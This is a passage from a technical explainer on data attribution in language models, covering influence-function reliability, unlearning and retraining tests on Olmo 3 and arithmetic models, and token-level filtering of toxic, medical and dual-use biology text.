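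| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA is small, at 16 more wrong answers per thousand questions, but very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 10^{-5}$). The evidence for MMLU STEM is borderline, and MMLU Social Sciences shows no clear effect. For ARC-Challenge, the documents identified as influential mattered slightly less than random ones. A developer with only these results should trust the SocialIQA scores somewhat and the ARC-Challenge scores hardly at all.

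Even for SocialIQA, a positive $d$ shows only that TrackStar can pick out relevant documents within a topic, because both sets of documents come from the same topic. It doesn't show that literature matters more for SocialIQA than travel does. To test that, researchers would have to compare the damage from unlearning different topics with the topics' positions on the map.

Matlin and colleagues did make such a comparison for a benchmark outside the original four, ToMBench, which tests reasoning about what other people think and feel. They unlearned each of 24 topics in turn and measured the damage on questions about hints, social blunders and stories in which people don't mean what they say. Unlearning text about social life did by far the most damage, lowering accuracy by about 12 percentage points on their main measure and 24 on another, after subtracting the damage from a general control.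 Unlearning science and technology made almost no difference. Unlearning social-life text did not affect accuracy on simple questions about false beliefs.

This effect is the largest in the study and is intuitive, but the attribution scores did not predict it. Social life ranked only in the middle of the topics by influence on these questions, and across topics the rank correlation between influence and damage was about zero. Matlin and colleagues accept this and base their claim about ToMBench on the unlearning alone. The base model also scored close to the ceiling on some of the ToMBench questions, which left little room for measurement.

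The exact procedure is hard to determine. The paper's method section gives 2,000 documents for both the influential and the random sets. HCAI-Lab's *Unlearning Checkpoints*, the collection of released models, also gives 2,000 for the influential sets but no size for the random ones. The figures of 200 and 1,000 come from a later replication, which produced the results in the table. For the released models, HCAI-Lab stopped unlearning when the model's general ability to predict text began to collapse, and kept the last checkpoint from before the collapse. The two models in a pair may therefore have gone through different amounts of unlearning.

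### Gradients from two models

The influence formula assumes that both gradients come from the same weights. Here, the documents' gradients come from the base model and the questions' gradients come from the Instruct model, whose weights instruction training has changed. This mismatch can make a helpful document appear harmful. In the earlier one-parameter example, the test loss is lowest at 2 and the base model's parameter is 3, so a document that pulls the parameter down is helpful. If instruction training then moves the parameter to 1.5, the same pull from there increases the loss.

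Most directions may change little when a model with billions of parameters gets a modest amount of further training, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Matlin and colleagues took this mixed arrangement from Ruis and colleagues. They argue that the Instruct model follows the benchmarks' prompts more reliably, and that taking the document gradients and curvature from the base model keeps the analysis tied to pretraining. As a check, they also computed versions with the base model's question gradients, but the published maps all use the mixed arrangement. The unlearning tests add another mismatch because they measure damage in the base model, while the scores concern the Instruct model's answers.

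### Missing code and mathematics

WebOrganizer's labels cover web pages and text extracted from PDFs, which make up 87% of the documents. The map leaves out the rest, which is mainly dedicated collections of code and mathematics, plus arXiv papers and a little Wikipedia text.

This matters most for the STEM benchmarks. Ruis and colleagues found code among the documents that demonstrate procedures, and Aryabumi and colleagues found that including code in the training mixture raised scores on natural-language reasoning. The map includes web pages about software development, which lean towards STEM in both pairs of benchmarks, but it doesn't show whether the main code collection helps more with science questions than industrial documentation does. Documentation may top the STEM columns partly because the map leaves out the data most likely to outrank it. Matlin and colleagues limit their claims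 to the sampled documents and don't extend them to the whole corpus.

### What a multiple-choice test can represent

Each cell of the two-by-two design contains only one benchmark, so any peculiarity of SocialIQA looks like a property of social reasoning. Its questions are short and informal, while MMLU's are closer in style to textbooks. If gradients pick up style as well as content, SocialIQA would favour informal text whatever kind of reasoning it required. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" are also loose, since ARC-Challenge counts as reasoning but its school science questions require a good deal of knowledge. Its profile resembled those of both knowledge benchmarks, so the clearest split is between SocialIQA and the other three benchmarks rather than between reasoning and knowledge.

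To address the worry about relying on one benchmark, Matlin and colleagues scored more tests, covering sarcasm, ambiguous pronouns, negotiation, moral judgement and social bias. They first checked that the model did better than guessing on each one. On one set of questions about how a character would behave, it scored 49% where guessing would give 50%, so they treated the result as a control. The model beat guessing by a wide margin on six tests, which became the main additional evidence.

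The book-club region scored positively on all six additional tests, which suggests that its influence isn't specific to SocialIQA. Otherwise, the new tests resembled SocialIQA less than the study's main conclusion would suggest. The regions that most consistently supported them included documentation about politics and about crime and law, which also supported the STEM benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues found that the top regions for SocialIQA contained slightly more social vocabulary than the corpus average (0.13 standard deviations), while those for the six additional tests contained less (−0.42). The evidence linking conversational text to social reasoning therefore comes mostly from SocialIQA and a few regions that also support other tests.

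### The cost of a map, and whether it transfers

The project used about 37,000 hours on H200 processors or their equivalent to label the corpus, compute the gradients, score six benchmarks and run the unlearning tests. The retraining experiments for *DataDecide* took about 22 times as many hours, on older processors and for much smaller models. Attribution therefore lets a university group study a 7-billion-parameter model with relatively little computing, but scoring less than half a per cent of the documents in one corpus still required a supercomputer.

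A map would be more useful if other developers could reuse it. In August 2026, Matlin and colleagues revised the paper to include two more models with public training data. Comma was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline was trained on a corpus from the DataComp-LM project. In both models, unlearning the influential documents again caused selective damage. But the map did not carry over, since the regions that supported a skill in Olmo 3 did not reliably support it in the other models.

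One plausible reason is that the same label covers different pages in different corpora. The contents of a small region, such as the book-club pages, may depend on a few websites that one corpus includes and another omits. A skill may also have several sources, so that a model whose corpus lacks one learns it from another. Matlin and colleagues present their maps as a guide to which changes are worth testing, and Ai2 says the results are not a recipe for improving social reasoning by adding literature.

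Both the model and the corpus changed, so the comparison can't separate these explanations from instability in the scores. Two models trained on Dolma 3 from different random starting weights might also produce different maps. If they did, part of the apparent difference between corpora would come from that instability.

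## Why influence scores can mislead

The unlearning tests on Olmo 3 supported the attribution scores for SocialIQA but not those for ARC-Challenge, and a researcher could not have told from the scores alone which set to trust. Influence scores can be wrong for several separate reasons, and fixing one problem often doesn't fix the others.

### An accurate answer to a different question

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence estimates worked for an image classifier with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates on larger networks. They removed one training example at a time, trained the network a little further from its existing weights, and compared the actual change in a test image's loss with the estimated change. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two on the hardest test image was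 0.87 for the small classifier but 0.22 for a 50-layer network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

The approximate Hessian was not the main problem. In a tiny network where the researchers could compute the Hessian exactly, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 when it didn't. Weight decay isn't a reliable fix, though, since several networks trained on CIFAR-10 did better without it. The ImageNet result is also weaker evidence about influence functions than it seems, because two more passes over all the photographs changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

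Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors, one from assuming a linear response and the other from approximating the inverse Hessian. The other three arise because influence estimates and retraining measure different things. Retraining starts from scratch, while an influence estimate describes a small move away from the existing weights. The damping used in the estimate penalises large moves, which retraining doesn't. And most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if no data is removed.

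The one-parameter example shows this last difference. The data are 1, 2 and 6, and the best parameter is their mean, 3. Suppose training stopped early, when the parameter was 4. Removing the 6 and finishing training moves the parameter to 1.5, a change of −2.5. But finishing training with the 6 included would have moved it to 3, so −1 of that change comes from the extra training rather than the removal.

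In every neural network they tried, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae, Ng and colleagues therefore wrote down the question that influence functions do answer. Let $\theta^s$ be the existing parameters and $z_m$ the example to remove. The new parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{N}L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

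where $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on example $i$ has moved from its current output. In words, the network gets worse at $z_m$ while changing its other outputs and its weights as little as possible. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three versions of the truth, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

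| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from existing weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The researchers removed only 20 random training examples per network, so the smaller figures are noisy, but the difference between the first and last columns is large. The PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. A map from data to capabilities requires the first column, which describes models trained without the data. Anyone who builds such a map from influence scores has to check them against retraining, even if they match the PBRF well.

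### The optimiser and the learning rate

Methods that follow the training run, such as TracIn, don't assume that training reached a minimum, but they make other assumptions. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting errors by comparing the methods' estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step and continuing the rest of the run as before.

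The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern models are trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Suppose a batch's gradient for one weight is 10, and one example contributes 4. Under plain gradient descent, leaving out the example shortens the step by 40%. An optimiser that divided by the current gradient's size would take the same step either way, since 10/10 and 6/6 are both 1. AdamW averages over many batches, so it falls between these cases.

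Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. For GPT-2, it raised the rank correlation between the scores and the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. For the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. Each training step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and later steps carry it forward. Lowering the learning rate a hundredfold raised the correlation for a small digit classifier from 0.21 to 0.79. When few training steps followed an example, the scores ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate.

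This favours short horizons when choosing data. Scoring each candidate by its effect a few steps ahead worked at least as well as scoring it over a whole run. For the digit classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at a high learning rate and 25 steps at a learning rate a hundred times lower.

### Whole runs and short windows

MAGIC differentiates the actual optimiser steps exactly, so it has no optimiser mismatch. Deng and colleagues didn't test it, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, did, using models that were learning arithmetic. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of web text and synthetic arithmetic. In the main runs, each made up half of the data. The arithmetic came in four families with equal numbers of tokens:

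- worked examples, which state a two-step problem and write out each result;
- primitive facts, which are single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps of a problem in English;
- code traces, which write the steps as assignments to a variable.

The test had 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. This order never appeared in the training data. Models trained only on web text solved none of the problems. The larger model solved all 200 after training on a third of its 3 billion tokens.

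Scoring the whole run of the 86-million-parameter model failed because the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even the lower rate multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about $3 \times 10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. The finite scores were hardly more useful. The largest was $5.5 \times 10^{30}$, and no deletion can change a loss by that much. In a run this sensitive, the derivative accurately predicts only the effects of changes far smaller than removing a piece of text.

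The researchers then capped the derivative as it passed back through the training run. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure is based on 12 retrained models, so judging from either one alone, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The cap also shrinks the scores of text seen early in training relative to text seen late, and the experiment doesn't separate that distortion from the effect of the run's length.

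Influence scores worked much better over short windows of training. Starting from each of four checkpoints of the larger model, the researchers trained for 100 more steps on new text and scored only the 512-token blocks used in those steps. They tested the scores by retraining from the same checkpoint 48 times per window, each time removing a random 1% of the blocks and keeping the rest in the same order.

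| Start of the window | Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS | Range over eight test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

A hundred steps isn't a safe length in general. In the smaller model, with half as many blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100-step windows, 0.28 for a 200-step window and −0.08 for a 400-step window. Very small batches also ruined the scores. Batch size and number of steps often changed together in these experiments, which makes it unclear which matters more. So a researcher with a new model would have to repeat the retraining test.

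The researchers also scored the same blocks with a simple dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint. This method put arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones, as expected, but it failed that test, with an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21.

The validated scores explain only a small part of learning. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the test loss by 0.08% to about 1.1%. In the windows the researchers checked, the number of problems solved rose by at most seven. The scores therefore describe small changes in the loss while the skill was forming, and adding up a few of these windows wouldn't explain the whole rise from 0 to 200 problems solved.

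### Single blocks and families of data

Influence scores that predict the effects of retraining in one run may not do so in another. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimiser or a damping setting. The rank correlations between the runs' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed gave similar results, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as they would by chance.

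The scores were accurate for their own runs, so they disagree because the same block affects each run differently. A developer who removed the blocks ranked most harmful and then restarted training with a new seed should therefore expect almost no benefit.

The pattern across families did carry over. For the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%, the researchers divided each family's share of the group by its share of all blocks. A ratio of 1 means the family appears as often as chance would predict. The table gives these ratios for the window in which the skill appears, along with the results of a separate experiment that deleted data and trained the model for eight passes over the rest. A model trained after deleting the same number of random blocks solved 148 problems.

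| Family | Among the most helpful | Among the most harmful | Problems solved after deletion (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |

Worked examples can be over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks because a block's score depends on how strongly it affects the measured loss, as well as in which direction. Blocks of arithmetic probably act on the same weights that the test problems use, so each one changes the loss a lot. Web text hardly affects those weights. Whether a block of arithmetic helps or harms may depend on details such as which numbers it contains and what the model has just trained on.

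Suppose half of the arithmetic blocks score +5 and half −5, while half of the web blocks score +1 and half −1. Both kinds of text average zero, but the highest and lowest scores all belong to arithmetic blocks. The real averages were also small, and their signs changed between windows. Worked examples could therefore score near zero on a map built from average scores, like the one for Olmo 3, even though the model trained without them solved none of the problems.

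The four arithmetic families ranked in the same order by over-representation and by how much damage deleting them caused. With only four families, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24, but the smaller model gave the same order.

The deletions also changed the share of arithmetic in the training data. Each removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, equal to all of one arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text. Deleting web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, which may explain why the model then did better than after random deletion. Deleting any arithmetic family lowered the share to 43%, so some of the damage may come from having less arithmetic of any kind. The small losses from deleting verbal procedures (4 problems) and code traces (9) suggest that this effect is modest compared with the 22 problems lost by deleting the primitive facts.

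### Influence that changes as the model learns

Influence scores from a single checkpoint miss how a training example's effect changes during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to list the properties of eight living things, including a dog, a sparrow and a pine. Such a network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. At first, training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow's properties, because the two share the properties of animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made the sparrow harder to learn.

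Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern over time. In another experiment, the researchers removed examples only for short periods. Removing an example did the most damage during the period when its estimated influence peaked.

Their estimate doesn't need a Hessian. It randomly varies the weights around a checkpoint and records whether the losses on two examples, $i$ and $j$, rise and fall together. If they do, training more on one should help with the other. Suppose that the model is moving between two ways of solving the task, $U$ and $V$, and that the random weights fall near them with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance of the two losses then includes the term

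$$\pi_U \pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ near $U$. If the move to $V$ lowers the loss on $i$ by 2 and on $j$ by 1, the term is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal but only 0.18 when they are 90% and 10%. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition. If the move lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

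Lee, Smith and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in the Pythia language models, between opening and closing delimiters such as brackets. Each type helped with the other very early in training and interfered with it later. These trends come from the estimate alone, so they are weaker evidence than the results from the small network, which retraining confirmed.

Adding up influence over many checkpoints, as TracIn does, can hide such changes. A document that helped early and did equal harm later would score zero, which may be fair as a measure of its total effect but would hide its role in early learning. Reporting scores separately for several stages would fix this. In the arithmetic experiment, worked examples were the most over-represented family before the model solved any test problems, but primitive facts had overtaken them by the time it solved 89.

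Scoring one training stage at a time can also mislead, because it leaves out how earlier data prepared the model. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic in either, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code solved 130 test problems and the other solved 26. Scores from the arithmetic stage couldn't assign any credit to the earlier code, and deleting code traces from that stage did no more damage than deleting random blocks. Some of the advantage was a head start, as the gap was smaller in separate, longer continuations that each removed some random data, where the code-pretrained model averaged 161 and the other averaged 130.

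### Groups and redundant sources

Interactions between documents matter more as a group grows. To a second approximation, removing a group $S$ changes the measurement by

$$\Delta(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j \in S}} b_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of removing document $i$ alone and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of removing $i$ and $j$ together. Adding up influence scores gives only the first sum. A group of 1,000 documents has 1,000 terms in that sum but 499,500 in the second. If every $a_i$ is 0.001 and every $b_{ij}$ is a hundred times smaller, the first sum comes to 1 and the second to about 5.

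Redundant documents are the clearest case. As with two overlapping sources, removing one document has little effect because the others contain the same information, but here there may be thousands of them. A small effect from removing one document therefore doesn't show that the group is unimportant. Suppose a model's chance of knowing a fact is $1 - 0.5^n$ after reading $n$ pages that state it. With ten pages, the chance is 99.9%. Removing any one page lowers it by about 0.1 percentage points, so adding up ten such effects predicts a loss of about 1 point, but removing all ten pages lowers it by 99.9 points.

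Summed scores can still work for small, mixed groups. The LDS of 0.99 in the arithmetic experiment came from removing a random 1% of blocks, which left plenty from every family. When Bae, Ng and colleagues removed larger shares of a small network's training data, the linear approximation's error rose sharply, and the gap between retraining from scratch and training further from the existing weights widened. A claim about a whole source therefore needs an experiment that removes all of it.

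Experiments on image generators also suggest that redundancy grows with the size of the dataset. According to the technology site Diario TI, Dai and Gifford reported in August 2026 that removing a single source changed a generated image less as the training set grew. They built models from components each trained on a different, overlapping part of the data, so they could remove every component trained on a given photograph, person or artist. Their datasets had between 256 and 162,770 images, and they reproduced the effect on a smaller scale by retraining from scratch. They also estimated that crediting an image to the most similar training picture produced more false attributions as the datasets grew. These experiments didn't involve language models, so the size of any similar effect in text is unknown.

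### What the score measures

Even an influence score that predicts its target perfectly may mislead if the target is the wrong one. Accuracy was zero at the start of the arithmetic model's first window, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues could still get meaningful scores because they used the loss as the target instead.

Computing influence scores from the loss instead of accuracy also changes what the scores mean. While accuracy was still zero, the loss had already fallen close to what a model could achieve by guessing digits. Text that scores as helpful at that stage may teach the model what answers look like rather than how to calculate them. Researchers can guard against this by also checking accuracy after deleting the data, as this study did for whole families.

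The format of the questions matters even more. The researchers gave their models the same arithmetic problems in seven formats. Accuracy reached 99% in some formats but never exceeded 2% in ordinary English. Every model scored zero when it had to give only the answer, because it went back to writing out the steps.

A column labelled "arithmetic" would therefore describe arithmetic in only one layout. This also makes the largest deletion effect harder to interpret. Worked examples were the only family in the test's format, so the model that solved nothing without them may have lost familiarity with the layout, the skill of chaining two operations, or both. Primitive facts share neither the layout nor the chaining, so the smaller loss from deleting them is better evidence about arithmetic itself. Testing the deletion models in several formats would help separate these explanations.

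### Comparison with simpler methods

A developer may not need an accurate causal estimate if a simpler method does the same job. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods with simple alternatives on three tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the documents that state them. No method was best on all three. In some applications, alternatives such as a language model used as a classifier matched or beat the attribution methods.

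The results also depended on the test setup. One test required methods to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. When the researchers added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals to answer toxic requests, the attribution methods did much worse. A method can do well on the easier version by detecting the topic or style of a toxic exchange, without distinguishing harmful replies from good refusals. For tracing facts, Jiao and colleagues paraphrased some of the text so that methods could not succeed by matching words alone.

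These tasks test whether a method is useful, and a method can be useful without being right about causes. A classifier can find toxic text whether or not that text made the model toxic, although it will miss examples whose harmful effect isn't visible in their wording. For cleaning a dataset, the classifier may be the better choice because it is simpler and needs no gradients. But its labels, like corroborative attributions, don't depend on the model, so they can't show which training data produced which capabilities.

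## Testing a link by filtering or unlearning data

Researchers can test a suspected link between text and an ability by removing the text and retraining, as Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did with whole families of arithmetic text. If the model loses the ability but keeps its other skills, the text contributed, though researchers still don't know which property of the text mattered. If the model keeps the ability, the result is harder to interpret, because the text may be irrelevant or redundant, or the researchers may have removed the wrong pieces.

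### Removing documents and removing tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, began with a failure of this kind. To find the training text that makes models produce toxic language, they trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, then used EK-FAC to estimate how much each document raised the probability of a large set of toxic completions. They removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

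Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but the model also got worse at ordinary text. Its perplexity rose by 21%, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 13%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 25 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.)

Many documents owed their high scores to punctuation and words like "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity. A long document with one abusive sentence might score low, and removing it would also remove all of its harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately and subtracted its influence on harmless completions:

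$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} \tilde H^{-1} \nabla L(x_{ij})$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is token $j$ of document $i$, $\tilde H$ is EK-FAC's approximate curvature, and $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the loss on toxic and harmless completions. If the word "the" has an influence of 5 on both kinds of completion, it scores 0. An insult with an influence of 4 on toxic completions and 1 on harmless ones scores 3.

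The researchers selected tokens with scores in the top 1%, starting with the documents that had the most and strongest of them. They added one neighbouring token on each side and stopped at 2% of the corpus. They then trained new models with the loss

$$-\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p(x_{ij}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p(x_{ij})$$

where $T_i$ is the set of selected tokens in document $i$. With $\lambda = 0$, the model still reads the selected tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With $\lambda = 1$, training pushes their probability down as hard as it would normally push it up.

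The table shows results for a model with 410 million parameters. The toxicity score is the highest score that a toxicity classifier gave to any of the model's 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over the prompts.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.57 | 20.8 |
| Replace documents that the classifier flags | 0.36 | 20.6 |
| Ignore the selected tokens ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.30 | 20.8 |
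| Penalise the selected tokens ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.14 | 21.9 |

Ignoring 2% of the tokens nearly halved toxicity without raising perplexity. Removing half the documents had not achieved this in the smaller model. The toxic influence was therefore concentrated in short stretches of text. Coalson and colleagues switched from documents to tokens and changed the scoring formula at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

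The penalty reduced toxicity even more than removal did. Across four models, it lowered the toxicity score by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. But the model learns something from a penalty that it doesn't learn from removal, so the extra benefit doesn't measure what the model learned from the original text.

Researchers took the difference between the billion-parameter Pythia model's average activations on toxic and harmless prompts, then added multiples of it while the model generated text. Adding more of it raised toxicity in the ordinary model, but in the penalised model, subtracting it raised toxicity to the maximum score of 1. This suggests that the penalised model learned to steer away from toxic language rather than never learning it.

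The results also depend heavily on the settings. The 410-million-parameter model's toxicity was 0.44 without the neighbouring tokens and 0.48 with two neighbours on each side. The penalty raised perplexity more in larger models, by 19% and 29% in the two with about a billion parameters, compared with 4% in the smallest. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training set.

### Filtering out medicine

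Filtering can also test whether a model learns a subject mainly from text about that subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

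To label medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features. They found 600 medical features in a 9-billion-parameter model and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended each marked stretch to adjacent tokens that activated at least one. Running this procedure over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it tell whether "virus" refers to a disease or to malicious software.

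In the most effective version of token filtering, the researchers replaced each medical token with a special marker and excluded the marker from the loss. A milder version, loss masking, let the model read the medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The researchers compared both versions with removing whole documents. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed biology capabilities less than document filtering did when both reduced medical capabilities by the same amount.

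An unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute to reach the same loss on medical papers as the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the markers. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both ratios are much larger than the corresponding differences in loss. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, for example, a 7,000-fold gap would mean a loss about 50% higher. The models also spanned only about a hundredfold range of compute, so the 7,000-fold estimate relies on extending the unfiltered trend well below the smallest model.

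On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Another language model rated answers to everyday health questions, and it scored those from token-filtered models as roughly 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science.

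The classifier flags tokens that contain medical knowledge, which may differ from the tokens the model learns it from, as Chang and colleagues found for single facts. The near-chance exam scores suggest that the two sets overlap a great deal in medicine. A similar filter might miss much more of the data behind a skill like reasoning, whose sources are harder to recognise.

Rathi and Radford then trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared these models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on chosen text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as the RMU model. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and the one trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as much. Filtering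 slows relearning but doesn't prevent it, and larger models recovered with less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute.

### Filtering out dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on larger models and a narrower subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. It removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final training stage with more specialised text. A second version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged, which reduced the share removed there to 5%. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

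The test had multiple-choice questions about related background knowledge that is not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, against 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and somewhat better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, possibly because they had learned general tricks for such tests. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or knowledge of subjects outside biology.

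The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was over ten times more than existing safeguards added after training could withstand. Rathi and Radford's document filter had a much smaller advantage over unlearning. The two results don't directly conflict, because O'Brien's group measured answers to questions while Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical papers. The studies also differed in subject, model size and the methods they compared with filtering.

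The filtered models could answer correctly when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts from the models but left their ability to read and apply new text. A map from data to capabilities needs to separate the two in this way, but the result also means that filtering offers little protection if a model can search for the missing information. Because the pretraining filter used only a list of terms, it must also have removed some harmless science, and the experiment can't show which part of the 8% taught the models the most.

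### Unlearning as a cheaper test

All of these tests require training a new model, which unlearning avoids. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* proposes UnTrac, which unlearns one dataset at a time by reversing the usual training step, so the weights move in the direction that raises the loss on that dataset. After $T$ steps, the dataset's estimated influence on a test set is the rise in the test loss:

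$$I = \sum_j \big[L(z'_j, \theta_T) - L(z'_j, \theta_0)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the finished model and $z'_j$ is the $j$th batch of test examples.

UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each training dataset. A faster version, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. For a single small step, the two versions give nearly the same result, because both approximate the dot product of the training and test gradients. Their results can differ as the number of steps grows.

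Unlearning might only discourage a model from answering in a certain format, so the paper tested UnTrac on tasks that separate content from format. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four tasks and measured their influence on questions such as "What is the number that comes after 0?", with answers in digits. This table compares the estimates with the results of retraining without each task. Each column is scaled to a mean of zero, so only differences within a column matter.

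| Training task | Retraining | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number, in digits | 1.26 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Next number, in words | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 1.58 |
| Length of a word, in digits | −1.06 | −0.57 | −1.10 | −1.08 |
| Length of a word, in words | −0.89 | −1.21 | −0.89 | −0.58 |

Both versions of UnTrac correctly rated the two next-number tasks as the most influential. UnTrac was still biased towards the test's format, since it overrated both tasks with answers in digits and underrated both with answers in words. The model had learned these tasks in a short fine-tuning run, so they were easier to unlearn than skills from pretraining.

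### Knowledge that survives unlearning

A model that fails a test after unlearning may still have the knowledge. To check for this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of facts that gave no clues about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event can't teach a model the year of another, so if accuracy returns on the facts left out of retraining, the model must still have had them after unlearning.

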